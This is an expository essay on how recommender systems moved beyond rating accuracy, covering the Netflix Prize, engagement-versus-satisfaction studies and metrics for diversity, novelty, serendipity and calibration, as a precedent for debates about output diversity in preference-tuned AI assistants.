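# What recommender systems learned beyond accuracy, and what it implies for diversity in AI assistants

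## Recommenders, preference-tuned assistants and the argument from precedent

A recommender system is software that chooses which existing items, such as videos, songs, products or posts, to show a particular person. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) traces its modern form to Tapestry, an email filter built at Xerox PARC in 1992, and to GroupLens, a 1994 system that found readers with similar tastes and recommended the news items those readers had rated highly. For years, researchers judged such systems mainly by how closely they predicted people's ratings. Researchers and companies then found that the items with the highest predicted ratings do not always make the most useful list, and they began to measure variety and deliberately add it.

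People now cite this history in a debate about AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers tune these assistants on judgements of which answer is better, and critics complain that the tuned models give everyone much the same answer. These critics see recommenders as a precedent because the people who built them optimised for immediate approval, lost something as a result, and recovered part of it by restoring variety. How far the comparison holds depends on how each technology works.

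### From catalogue to slate

A large service has too many items to weigh each one carefully on every visit, so its software narrows the choice in stages, starting with a pool of candidates retrieved by quick methods. The social network X, formerly Twitter, for example, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). X says the feed's candidates are posts from accounts a person follows and posts that a machine-learning model finds across the rest of the platform.

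Next the software scores each candidate. Castells and Jannach write this step as a function f(u, i) that returns a number for how useful item i would be to user u. The system recommends the item with the highest score, or the top N when it needs a list. The builders have to decide what the number represents. In GroupLens it was a predicted rating. An earlier ranking formula that Twitter published weighted the predicted probabilities of different reactions, and an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the formula gave heavy weight to the probability of a "not interested" response.

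Because f scores every item on its own, ten near-copies of one good item will all score well. The service can correct for this in the last stage, when it assembles the slate, the list of items shown at one time. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) describe how their company did this. A Netflix homepage had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos, chosen from tens of thousands of possible rows for a typical member. Before 2015 a fixed template assigned a type of row to each position on the page. Netflix then replaced the template with an algorithm that selects and orders rows for both relevance and diversity. It did so because a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, because members' moods vary from evening to evening, and because several people in a household often share one account. A varied page is more likely to include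 something that suits whoever is watching and their mood, and this benefit can appear within a single visit.

The system also logs each visit, and its builders use the logs to train the next version of the scorer. Some of the logged feedback is explicit, such as a star rating, but most is implicit, such as a play, click or purchase. Netflix logged what each member watched, on which device and at what time of day, where in the product the member found it, and which recommendations the member saw and did not play. Implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy. Castells and Jannach point out that a purchase does not mean the buyer liked the item, and that most implicit datasets contain no negative signal, so an item is either marked or missing. The rating format can affect how much explicit feedback users give. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*,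 reported that when Netflix tested thumbs up or down on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016, it collected 200% more ratings than with stars. Netflix retired the stars the following year.

### Accuracy and the Netflix Prize

For most of this period, "accuracy" meant rating error. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted ratings and the ratings people actually gave. A perfect score is zero, and squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

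The Netflix Prize made this number famous. On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered one million dollars to the first team that could predict a hidden set of ratings with an error ten per cent below that of its own system, Cinematch. These figures come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gave an RMSE of about 1.05 stars. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. More than 50,000 contestants took part. On 26 July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Twenty minutes later a rival team submitted an entry with the same score to four decimal places, but lost because its entry arrived second.

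Nearly three years of work reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star. Feuerverger and colleagues think that was close to the best anyone could do with the data, because people do not rate films consistently.

An improvement of a tenth of a star may not make recommendations better. A post on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raised this doubt while the prize was still open. It noted that RMSE penalises an error on a film the person would never watch as much as an error on a film they would love, whereas a recommender only has to find the ten or so films the person will love. Suppose someone would give four films 5, 4, 1 and 1 stars. A system that predicts 3.9, 4, 1 and 1 has an RMSE of 0.55 but ranks the second-best film first. Another predicts 5, 4, 3 and 3, which puts the two good films in the right order even though its RMSE is far worse, at 1.41.

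Researchers had a second family of measures for this purpose. Precision is the share of recommended items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are recommended. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, computed both for 10,339 members of BookCrossing, a book-swapping community. They hid a quarter of each member's books, produced ten recommendations from the rest, and counted how many hidden books appeared. For a standard algorithm, precision was 3.64%, or roughly one recommended book in 27. The misses could include books that a member would have enjoyed but had never come across, because the only evidence of relevance was what the member had already picked up.

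Precision in the top ten fixes one fault of RMSE by ignoring errors far down the ranking. Like RMSE, though, it doesn't measure whether a list covers a reader's different interests. Ziegler and colleagues describe Amazon customers who had bought much of Hermann Hesse's prose and whose top five recommendations were all Hesse titles. Such a list can have perfect precision and still be poor for a reader who also likes historical novels and travel writing.

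Netflix never put the winning entry from its prize contest into service. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, explain that it was unclear whether the extra accuracy would earn enough to justify the engineering. Netflix did adopt algorithms from the contest's first year, as a commenter on FlowingData (2012) pointed out, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt confirm that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings in production in 2015. Calling the contest a waste, as some people do, therefore goes too far, but the predictions had become less important. When Netflix posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Once it streamed films, it could observe the watching directly, and it concluded that it had much better ways to help people choose than concentrating on titles with a high predicted rating. The episode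 is good evidence that a gain in rating accuracy can be worth little to a business, but much weaker evidence for the value of variety, because cost and a change in the available data explain most of what Netflix did.

### The complaint of 2006

Work beyond accuracy usually starts from *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*, a short paper by McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006), members of the research group behind GroupLens. They wrote that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and had even harmed it, and that the recommendations that score best on the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful to people. They called their arguments informal and asked researchers to build evaluation around the user. McNee's dissertation of the same year, *Meeting User Information Needs in Recommender Systems* (2006), argues that the metrics fall short because people come to a recommender to find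 new information, so the right list depends on what a person is looking for at that moment as well as on their general taste.

McNee and Konstan already had some evidence from the BookCrossing study, which they co-authored. Besides the offline test, the team surveyed 2,125 members, who each saw one list of ten books, rated the individual books, and then rated the list as a whole. The researchers had reordered the lists to move up books on different subjects, giving dissimilarity a weight from 0% (the original ranking) to 90%. As the weight increased, ratings of individual books fell, in line with the accuracy metrics. But for lists from an item-based algorithm, which recommends books similar to those a member already likes, satisfaction with the whole list rose to a peak at about 40% and then declined, ending below its starting point. At 40%, no more than three of the ten books had changed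 on average.

The rise was modest and significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. Diversifying had no measurable effect on satisfaction with lists from a user-based algorithm, which recommends what similar members like. The researchers suspected that sameness is a bigger problem in item-based lists to begin with, which would explain why variety helped only those lists. The survey supports the claim that a list is more than the sum of its items, but it measured how people felt about one list on one occasion, so it cannot show whether varied lists keep people coming back.

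Researchers came to agree with the complaint faster than they changed their practice. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, who included staff of Netflix and LinkedIn, wrote that error on held-out ratings had been by far the dominant way to evaluate recommenders offline, even though the community generally agreed that it was inadequate. They explained that people receive lists of items, not ratings.

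### Preference tuning and output diversity

Assistants learn from a different kind of rating, a judge's immediate comparison of two answers to the same request. Preference tuning begins with a language model that can already write fluent text. Developers give it a prompt, collect two answers, and ask a person or another model which one is better. They repeat this for many prompts, then train the model to make the preferred kind of answer more probable and the other kind less so. Some developers first fit a separate "reward model" that predicts the judges' choices and then train the assistant to score well on those predictions, while others train the assistant on the pairs directly.

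A language model normally writes with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Output diversity is how much those answers differ. If a hundred authors ask an assistant to name a village in a fantasy novel and most get one of three names, output diversity on that prompt is low. This is hard to notice from a single conversation, because each author sees only one good name and would have to ask again or compare answers with others to find the repetition. Low diversity is fine when a question has one correct answer, such as what 17 times 23 equals. Critics hold that preference tuning reduces output diversity, for reasons that a later section examines.

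### Four premises

Spelled out in steps, the argument from precedent has four premises.

1. Optimising immediate feedback leaves lasting value unserved. A click or a rating records a reaction in the moment. Software that its builders train to raise such reactions will neglect whatever people come to value later, or value without reacting to it.

2. In recommenders, part of that loss came from sameness and too little exploration, and adding variety recovered some of it. Exploration means showing an uncertain option in order to learn about it, at some expected short-run cost. This is a claim about what experiments found, and it could be false even if immediate feedback does mislead. A headline that earns a click and then disappoints is a failure of quality, and a more varied set of disappointing headlines would not fix it.

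3. Preference-tuned assistants are in a relevantly similar position. The judge's choice between two answers plays the part of the click, and the narrowing of answers plays the part of the all-Hesse list. The word "relevantly" carries most of the weight here, since the two technologies differ in many ways and the dispute is over which differences matter.

4. Developers can apply the remedies that worked for recommenders to single generated answers. A recommender can spread its bets across a slate. An assistant usually returns one answer, so any variety has to come from offering several options inside that answer or from giving different answers to different people and on different occasions.

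Proponents conclude that reduced output diversity in assistants is at least partly a defect. A good deal of the narrowing could still be unobjectionable, such as the disappearance of wrong or incoherent answers.

If the last premise is false and the remedies do not transfer, the sameness of assistants could still be a defect, but recommender engineers would not have shown how to fix it. The argument depends more on the claim that variety recovered lost value in recommenders. If that claim is false, the precedent gives no reason to want variety in assistants, however similar the two technologies are. The following sections test these premises, beginning with the gap between an immediate rating and what a person values over time.

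## Immediate ratings and what users value over time

The argument from precedent starts with the claim that software tuned to immediate reactions neglects what people value later. Testing this claim requires separating five things that discussions of recommenders often treat as the same. A click, a like or a minute of watching records what a person did with an item. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Satisfaction afterwards is their judgement of an item, or of a whole visit, once it is over. Retention is also a record of behaviour, showing whether they keep coming back over weeks or months. A person's considered good is what they would endorse for their own life after thinking it over, and no platform measures it directly.

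Suppose someone opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight. The app records an hour of watching, which counts as strong engagement. Their stated preference depends on the question, because they wanted to watch for ten minutes but might have said after each video that they would like another. At midnight they may have liked most of the videos and still regret the hour. If they open the app again the next night, that counts as good retention, whether they came back for the videos or out of habit. Their considered good is the hardest to judge. If they had to be up at six, they would probably have been better off stopping earlier. If they had spent the day nursing a sick relative, the hour may have been the best part of the day and the ten-minute plan too strict.

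*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) uses "behaviourism" to mean building and judging recommenders from what users do, and ignoring what users say when the two disagree. The paper gives two possible explanations for such a disagreement. Users may not understand their own wishes, in which case following their behaviour produces good recommendations. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour reinforce it. The paper mentions a 2014 conference talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company's key measure, viewing, could not distinguish a member who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

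They accept that behavioural data usually predict behaviour better than ratings do. They are interested in the exceptions, such as eating more healthily, using less energy or changing one's taste in music, where a person's past behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it leaves open how often the second explanation is right.

### A model of staying too long

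In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of a platform whose owners want only to make users happy but can observe only how long users stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from a profit motive.

In the model, a user watches a stream of items one at a time and makes decisions with two systems. System 2 is reflective, and its preferences are assumed to be the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item.

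Each item is worth v̄ on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested. Consuming it also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. On average, the session the person wants is therefore 1/(1 − q) items long and has a net value of (v̄ − W)/(1 − q).

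System 1 can prolong the session. Each item grips it with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", the quality that makes people eat one more potato chip. When an item grips system 1, the person moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. After system 2 is done, the person stays for a further p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and returns nothing. Putting the two phases together gives:

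Expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 will do. If the expected net value is negative, the person does not open it.

If v̄ = 3 and W = 1, as in one of the paper's plots, and q = 0.8, the person wants five items on average. That is ten minutes of video if each item lasts two minutes. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

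| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Minutes | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stops visiting) |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 increases time spent by 80% and lowers the user's own valuation by 40%. Engineers who tested the change by session length alone would call it a success. They would keep seeing gains until p passed about 0.91, when the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that along a path like this one, the setting that maximises time spent always leaves the user with zero net value. They compare the sudden exit to a heavy user one day deleting their account.

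Suppose the platform had instead found videos that hold system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.89 with p still at zero. The average session would again be nine items, but its net value would be 18. Because average session length is the same in both cases, the engineers cannot tell from it whether they have made the user better or worse off.

The formulas also apply to someone who means to watch for ten minutes but stays for an hour. If that happens on an average night, they watch 25 more items than they wanted and lose 25 units of value. They would keep opening the app only if the five items they wanted made up for that loss, which requires each to be worth at least six times the alternative use of the time. Someone who stays that long every night and keeps returning either gets a great deal from the first ten minutes or returns for a reason the model leaves out.

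Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. If gripping videos are also better, so that v̄ rises from 3 by the same amount as p, the user in the example does best at a p of about 0.55. Time spent peaks at about 0.94, where net value has fallen back to zero. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content people spend most time on differs from the content that is best for them only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest longer while being worth less per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. When no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the value users get.

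In an extension of the model, the user picks the next item from several suggestions. More suggestions give system 2 a better best option, but they also make it more likely that one of them will catch system 1 first. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. The number of suggestions that maximises time spent therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although the paper constructs a case where the reverse is true. A longer list of suggestions is not necessarily more varied, but the result suggests that adding choice can have drawbacks for the user.

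These results show what can happen, but Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p or q for any real service, and they assume that people predict well what a visit will be worth to them. They suggest checks for platforms, such as counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay, and asking users what they thought of the time they spent. Researchers have since compared engagement with users' own answers in practice.

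### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm, which ordered tweets by predicted engagement, would have shown each person. It also collected the ten tweets a reverse-chronological feed would have shown, which were the most recent from accounts the person followed. The researchers mixed the two sets at random and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it when using Twitter.

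Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, its choices expressed more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would make people happier and less angry, since companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers instead reported more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness and anger.

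In their 2025 audit in PNAS Nexus, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say, because stated preferences may predict behaviour badly and respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. This objection partly applies to the political result, since people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict. Readers' reports of feeling angrier and thinking worse of the other side come from the same survey, so they cannot settle whether the stated preferences are accurate.

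The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets already collected, keeping the ten that the person said they most wanted. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, but much of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed at about the same level. Asking people what they wanted therefore gave them a politically narrower feed, which shows that a better measure of what people want can reduce variety. The result may not hold for a platform with millions of candidates, because this feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked for engagement.

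The audit asked about single tweets at a single time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It also did not ask people whether their time had been well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring what people value on reflection. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained a separate model on each kind of answer. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by one of the two models or at random.

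Among people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles, the "actual" recommendation did better on immediate measures. Of those who received it, 52% chose to read it, against 40% for the "ideal" one, and its readers enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But readers of the ideal article were more likely to feel that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time had been well spent, and they said they were somewhat more likely to use the service again. Satisfaction after reading thus includes both enjoyment and perceived benefit, and the article that rates higher on one can rate lower on the other. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

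This is the best evidence here that immediate feedback can miss something people care about on reflection. But it rests on one article per person and on what participants said they would do next, because nobody observed whether they came back. Some participants may also have given "ideal" answers that sounded respectable rather than ones they believed.

### Surveys about single items

Platforms have tried to close the gap by asking users better questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people, most of them from companies that rank content. Five of the seven platforms present already used item-level surveys, which ask a user about a single item, such as whether a post was worth their time. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of people produce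 most of the clicks and likes.

Few people answer surveys, so engineers train a model to predict everyone else's answers and feed its predictions into the ranking. These predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so the model accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in them. Participants said that asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry, and that it is hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question.

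Many participants had also found that engagement tends to rise as quality scores fall. A quality score gives an item the same rating for every viewer, for instance as informative, toxic or spam. In a 2020 internal analysis, Facebook found that its widest-reaching posts drew fewer "good for the world" and more "bad for the world" answers than the average post. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The link does not appear everywhere, and several participants thought it was strongest for politics and health, which fits the Twitter audit.

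Engagement and quality can look opposed among the posts people see even if they are unrelated in the full pool, because a ranking that rewards both will show a low-quality post only if it is very engaging. A low quality score also does not mean that the viewer got nothing from the item, so these scores are less direct evidence of what users value than users' own answers. Still, the participants believed that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention. On some platforms, changes have had opposite effects in the short and long run, as a later section describes.

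In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta showed users a short survey immediately after a recommended video, asking how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they asked other users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time.

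They then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model that used each person's recent behaviour and other background data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. The new question was especially useful for people with little history on the platform.

To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict whether a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for a given video. The system then moved a video up if the predicted probability was above 0.76 and down if it was below 0.38. In a 14-day experiment, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. (The paper labels these changes both as per cent and as percentage points.)

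The gain in retention is statistically significant by the usual standard, but tiny and barely distinguishable from zero. The fall in complaints is much more convincing. Bakhshi and colleagues say that next-day return and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value to users. The experiment still shows that asking a different question can improve several measures at once, without the loss of engagement that Khambatta and colleagues found. This may be partly because the question about returning is close to what the platform already wanted to increase.

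### Engagement against no prediction at all

The strongest evidence in favour of immediate feedback comes from experiments in which companies kept some users on a roughly chronological feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have run such experiments for months or years, and in each case those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep returning.

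The public figures concern time and volume. In one Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, over three months, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. For retention itself there is only the participants' word, though they came from competing companies and agreed. (What chronological feeds do to people's political attitudes is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

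Time spent is weak evidence that a feed serves its users, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a user can benefit from spending less time. Retention is stronger evidence, because in that model the reflective system 2 decides whether to open the app. If engagement ranking mainly kept people scrolling against their better judgment, more of them should have stayed away. Instead, more came back than under a feed that doesn't predict what they like.

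However, the standard feeds in these experiments used quality scores and other terms alongside predicted engagement, so their advantage can't be credited to engagement alone. The other terms may account for much of it, since switching to a chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows that engagement carries information about what people want, but not how much more a better signal would carry.

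Retention can also come from habit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't change, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out habit formation, which research they cite suggests may play a major part in overconsumption. If each long evening on an app makes the next visit more automatic, users no longer decide reflectively whether to open it, and they may return more often even as its net value to them falls. Meta's question has the same weakness, because someone who checks the app compulsively can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Surveys of satisfaction with a whole service might separate habit from value, but participants in the workshop said that most ranking changes affect the results too little to detect. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction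 rose by 0.5%.

The evidence supports the first premise of the argument from precedent in a limited form. Engagement misses part of what people say they want, most clearly for political posts, and part of what they think is good for them, at least when choosing a news article. How much this harms them over months or years is unknown, because the long experiments measured use and the studies that asked about benefit were short. Immediate feedback does track lasting value to some extent, since ranking by it keeps more people coming back than ranking without any prediction. The evidence does not yet support variety as the remedy. The platforms changed what they scored each item on but still scored items one by one, and in the Twitter audit, the feed based on what people said they wanted was narrower than the one based on engagement.

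## Diversity, novelty, serendipity and coverage

Variety depends on how the items in a list relate to one another, to the person who receives them and to what everyone else receives, so scores for single items can't capture it. Researchers measure these relations separately, and a list can score well on one measure and badly on another. Judging whether variety recovered lost value in recommenders therefore requires knowing which kind engineers added and how they measured it.

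### Six measures on two short lists

Suppose a reader's last ten books were six by Hermann Hesse, two historical novels and two travel books. A bookshop's software can show her one of two lists. The Hesse list has five more of his novels. The mixed list has three of those novels, one historical novel and one travel book.

Diversity, in the narrow sense, is how much the items in a list differ from one another. Schedl, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research*, give mean pairwise distance as one of its most common formulas:

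Diversity(L) = Σ d(i, j) / (|L| × (|L| − 1))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the list L, |L| is the number of items, and d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j. Whoever uses the measure has to choose how to define distance. If two books are 0 apart when they belong to the same group (Hesse, historical or travel) and 1 apart when they don't, the Hesse list scores 0. Seven of the ten pairs of books in the mixed list combine different groups, so it scores 0.7.

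Ziegler and colleagues measured the opposite, intra-list similarity, by adding up the similarities of all pairs of items. The sum grows with the length of the list, so it is only useful for comparing lists of equal length. Neither formula accounts for order. A list that opens with five Hesse novels and closes with five travel books gets the same score as one that alternates them, even though a reader who stops after five books would see no travel books in the first list.

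Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over categories:

Entropy = −Σ s(c) ln s(c)

Here s(c) is the share of the list that falls in category c. Entropy is zero when every item is in one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. The Hesse list scores 0 and the mixed list 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three categories.

Novelty is how unfamiliar an item is to the person who receives it. A shop rarely knows this, so the usual formula estimates it from popularity:

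Novelty of item i = −log₂ pop(i)

Here pop(i) is the share of users who have rated item i. A book that half the members have rated scores 1, and a book that one member in 1,024 has rated scores 10. Suppose the shares for the five Hesse novels are 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16. Their average novelty is 2.8. The mixed list keeps the first three and adds a historical novel that half the members have rated and a travel book that a quarter have rated. Its average novelty is 2.0, so the more diverse list is less novel.

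Serendipity is the share of the list that is both unexpected and useful:

Serendipity(L) = (number of items both unexpected and useful) / |L|

Researchers usually measure usefulness by asking people or looking at their ratings, and unexpectedness by how far an item is from the things a person already likes. Suppose a book counts as unexpected if the reader has never read its author, and that she loves the travel book but gives up on the historical novel. The mixed list scores 0.2, because one of its five books is both unexpected and useful. The Hesse list scores 0 however much she enjoys it, because none of its books is unexpected.

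Coverage has two meanings. Schedl and colleagues use the word for the proportion of cases in which a system can make a prediction, which is low when many users or items are new. Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's list. If the shop stocks 100 books, each of the two lists covers 5% of them. If the shop shows the mixed list to every customer, coverage is still 5%, so the measure is informative only when different people get different lists. Spread is the entropy of the distribution of items over everyone's lists, and it distinguishes a book the shop showed once from one it showed a thousand times. Schedl and colleagues prefer moderate spread, because a shop that shows every book equally often will show many people books they don't want.

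A list is calibrated when its mix of categories matches the mix of the person's interests, an idea that Harald Steck formalised in 2018. Ziegler's group had a similar aim some years earlier, and the University of Freiburg's *Next Generation Recommender Systems* describes lists that reflect all of a person's major interests in proportion. (The group's algorithm only rewards dissimilarity, however, and has no term for the proportions.) One can measure the mismatch as a divergence:

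Calibration gap = Σ p(c) ln( p(c) / q(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of category c in the person's history and q(c) is its share in the list. The gap is zero when the two match. It is infinite if the list omits a category that appears in the history, so in practice one first blends a little of p, say 1%, into q.

| Measure | Hesse list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 0.7 |
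| Entropy over categories | 0 | 0.95 |
| Average novelty | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Serendipity | 0 | 0.2 |
| Catalogue coverage (100 books) | 5% | 5% |
| Calibration gap (0 is a perfect match) | 1.54 | 0 |

The better-calibrated list is also the more diverse one here, but that changes if the shop swaps one more Hesse novel for a historical one. Mean pairwise distance rises to 0.8 and entropy to 1.05, while calibration gets worse because the reader's history is 60% Hesse. For someone who has read only Hesse, an all-Hesse list is perfectly calibrated. Calibration keeps a person's minor interests from being crowded out, but it gives no reason to show them anything outside their existing interests.

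### Hard cases

A random list does very well on several of these measures. Suppose the software picks five books at random from a large catalogue and gets a tax manual, a cookbook, a guide to sheep diseases, a chess primer and a biography, each rated by one member in 1,024. Mean pairwise distance is 1.0 and entropy is 1.61, both the highest possible for five items, and average novelty is 10. The list does badly only on the measures that take account of the reader. Its serendipity is 0 if she wants none of the books, and its calibration gap is 4.6, the worst possible with 1% blending.

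A news app's slate of ten articles about the same bank failure, each from a different outlet, is harder to judge. The slate scores 1.0 for diversity if the distance between two articles depends on the outlet and 0 if it depends on the event, so choosing a distance means deciding which kind of similarity matters. Entropy over broad categories doesn't help, since ten articles filed under "business" score 0 whether they cover one bank failure or ten unrelated stories. Each article scores high on novelty because it is only hours old and few people have opened it, although the tenth contains little that the first nine did not. The serendipity formula counts each item separately, so all ten may count if the news was unexpected and useful. Yet someone studying how the press covers a crisis might want this slate.

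That decision can go wrong in small ways too. Ziegler and colleagues measured the distance between books using Amazon's subject tree, which sorts writers in some genres by initial letter. Two science-fiction writers therefore counted as closer if their surnames began with the same letter. The researchers thought the effect was marginal but acknowledged that an algorithm's measure of diversity may not match a reader's.

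A list can also be varied but already familiar. A reader may receive five obscure books on five subjects, all of which she has borrowed from a library whose records the shop doesn't have. The list would have maximum diversity and high novelty by the popularity formula, but none of the books would be new to her. Schedl and colleagues accept that popularity only approximates novelty and that a better estimate requires asking people. In the BookCrossing survey, researchers asked members which books they had already read and scored those as 5, while members rated the others from 1 to 4. A list containing only books the member had already read would have earned the highest possible average. The fall in ratings of individual books as the lists became more diverse may therefore partly reflect fewer familiar titles, and not only less appealing ones.

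Familiar recommendations are worse for some products than for others. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of recommending bananas to grocery shoppers, which is accurate but useless because nearly everyone buys bananas anyway. But people often enjoy hearing a song again, and a music service that never repeated one would annoy them. Schedl and colleagues also warn that people may not be able to understand or rate items that are too novel.

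### Measuring surprise from logs

Serendipity is especially hard to compute from a service's records, because they show what a person chose but not whether it surprised them. Researchers therefore use proxies. Some measure how much an item differs from the person's past choices. Others build a deliberately crude recommender, such as one that always suggests the most popular items, and count an item as unexpected if that recommender would not have suggested it.

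Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) object in *SPADE* that these substitutes usually capture either similarity to the person's history or popularity, whereas a serendipitous item must be low on both. Suppose the Hesse reader has never bought a thriller. The year's bestselling thriller would score as serendipitous on a measure that used only distance from her history, although she has already seen it in shop windows. If the measure used only low popularity, an obscure Hesse novella would score well despite being a predictable choice for her.

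One study tested three common measures (novelty and two measures of surprise) on five datasets with five algorithms, one of which recommended items at random. On MIND, a news-reading dataset, random recommendations had an accuracy of 0.0006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.529 for the best algorithm, but they scored highest on both measures of surprise. On three of the datasets, the novelty score for random recommendations was infinite, presumably because some items had no recorded users and the logarithm of zero is not finite. These results are a fair criticism of the measures as tested, but those versions left out usefulness. The standard formula counts only items that are both unexpected and useful, so it would give most random lists a score near zero.

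SPADE, the proposed replacement, places every item on two axes, popularity and similarity to the person's history. The items that no other item beats on both axes form a boundary, called a Pareto frontier, and are the obvious recommendations. An item's score is its distance from the nearest point on this boundary, and an algorithm gets the score only if the item appears among the person's choices that the researchers held back. In one case, a viewer who mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers had also watched *Retroactive*, a little-known science-fiction film from 1997. Its popularity was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its similarity to the viewer's history was 0.46, so it lay far from the boundary, and an algorithm that recommended it would have scored well.

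The method works only if its two axes, popularity and similarity to the user's history, are separate. Cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing items by who has used them, tends to be higher for popular items. With that measure, the points would fall along a diagonal, the boundary would shrink towards a single point, and "unlike your history" would mean much the same as "unpopular". Vente and colleagues instead use pointwise mutual information, which tends to be higher for rare items. An engineer who combines popularity and similarity without checking how they are related may be measuring the same thing twice.

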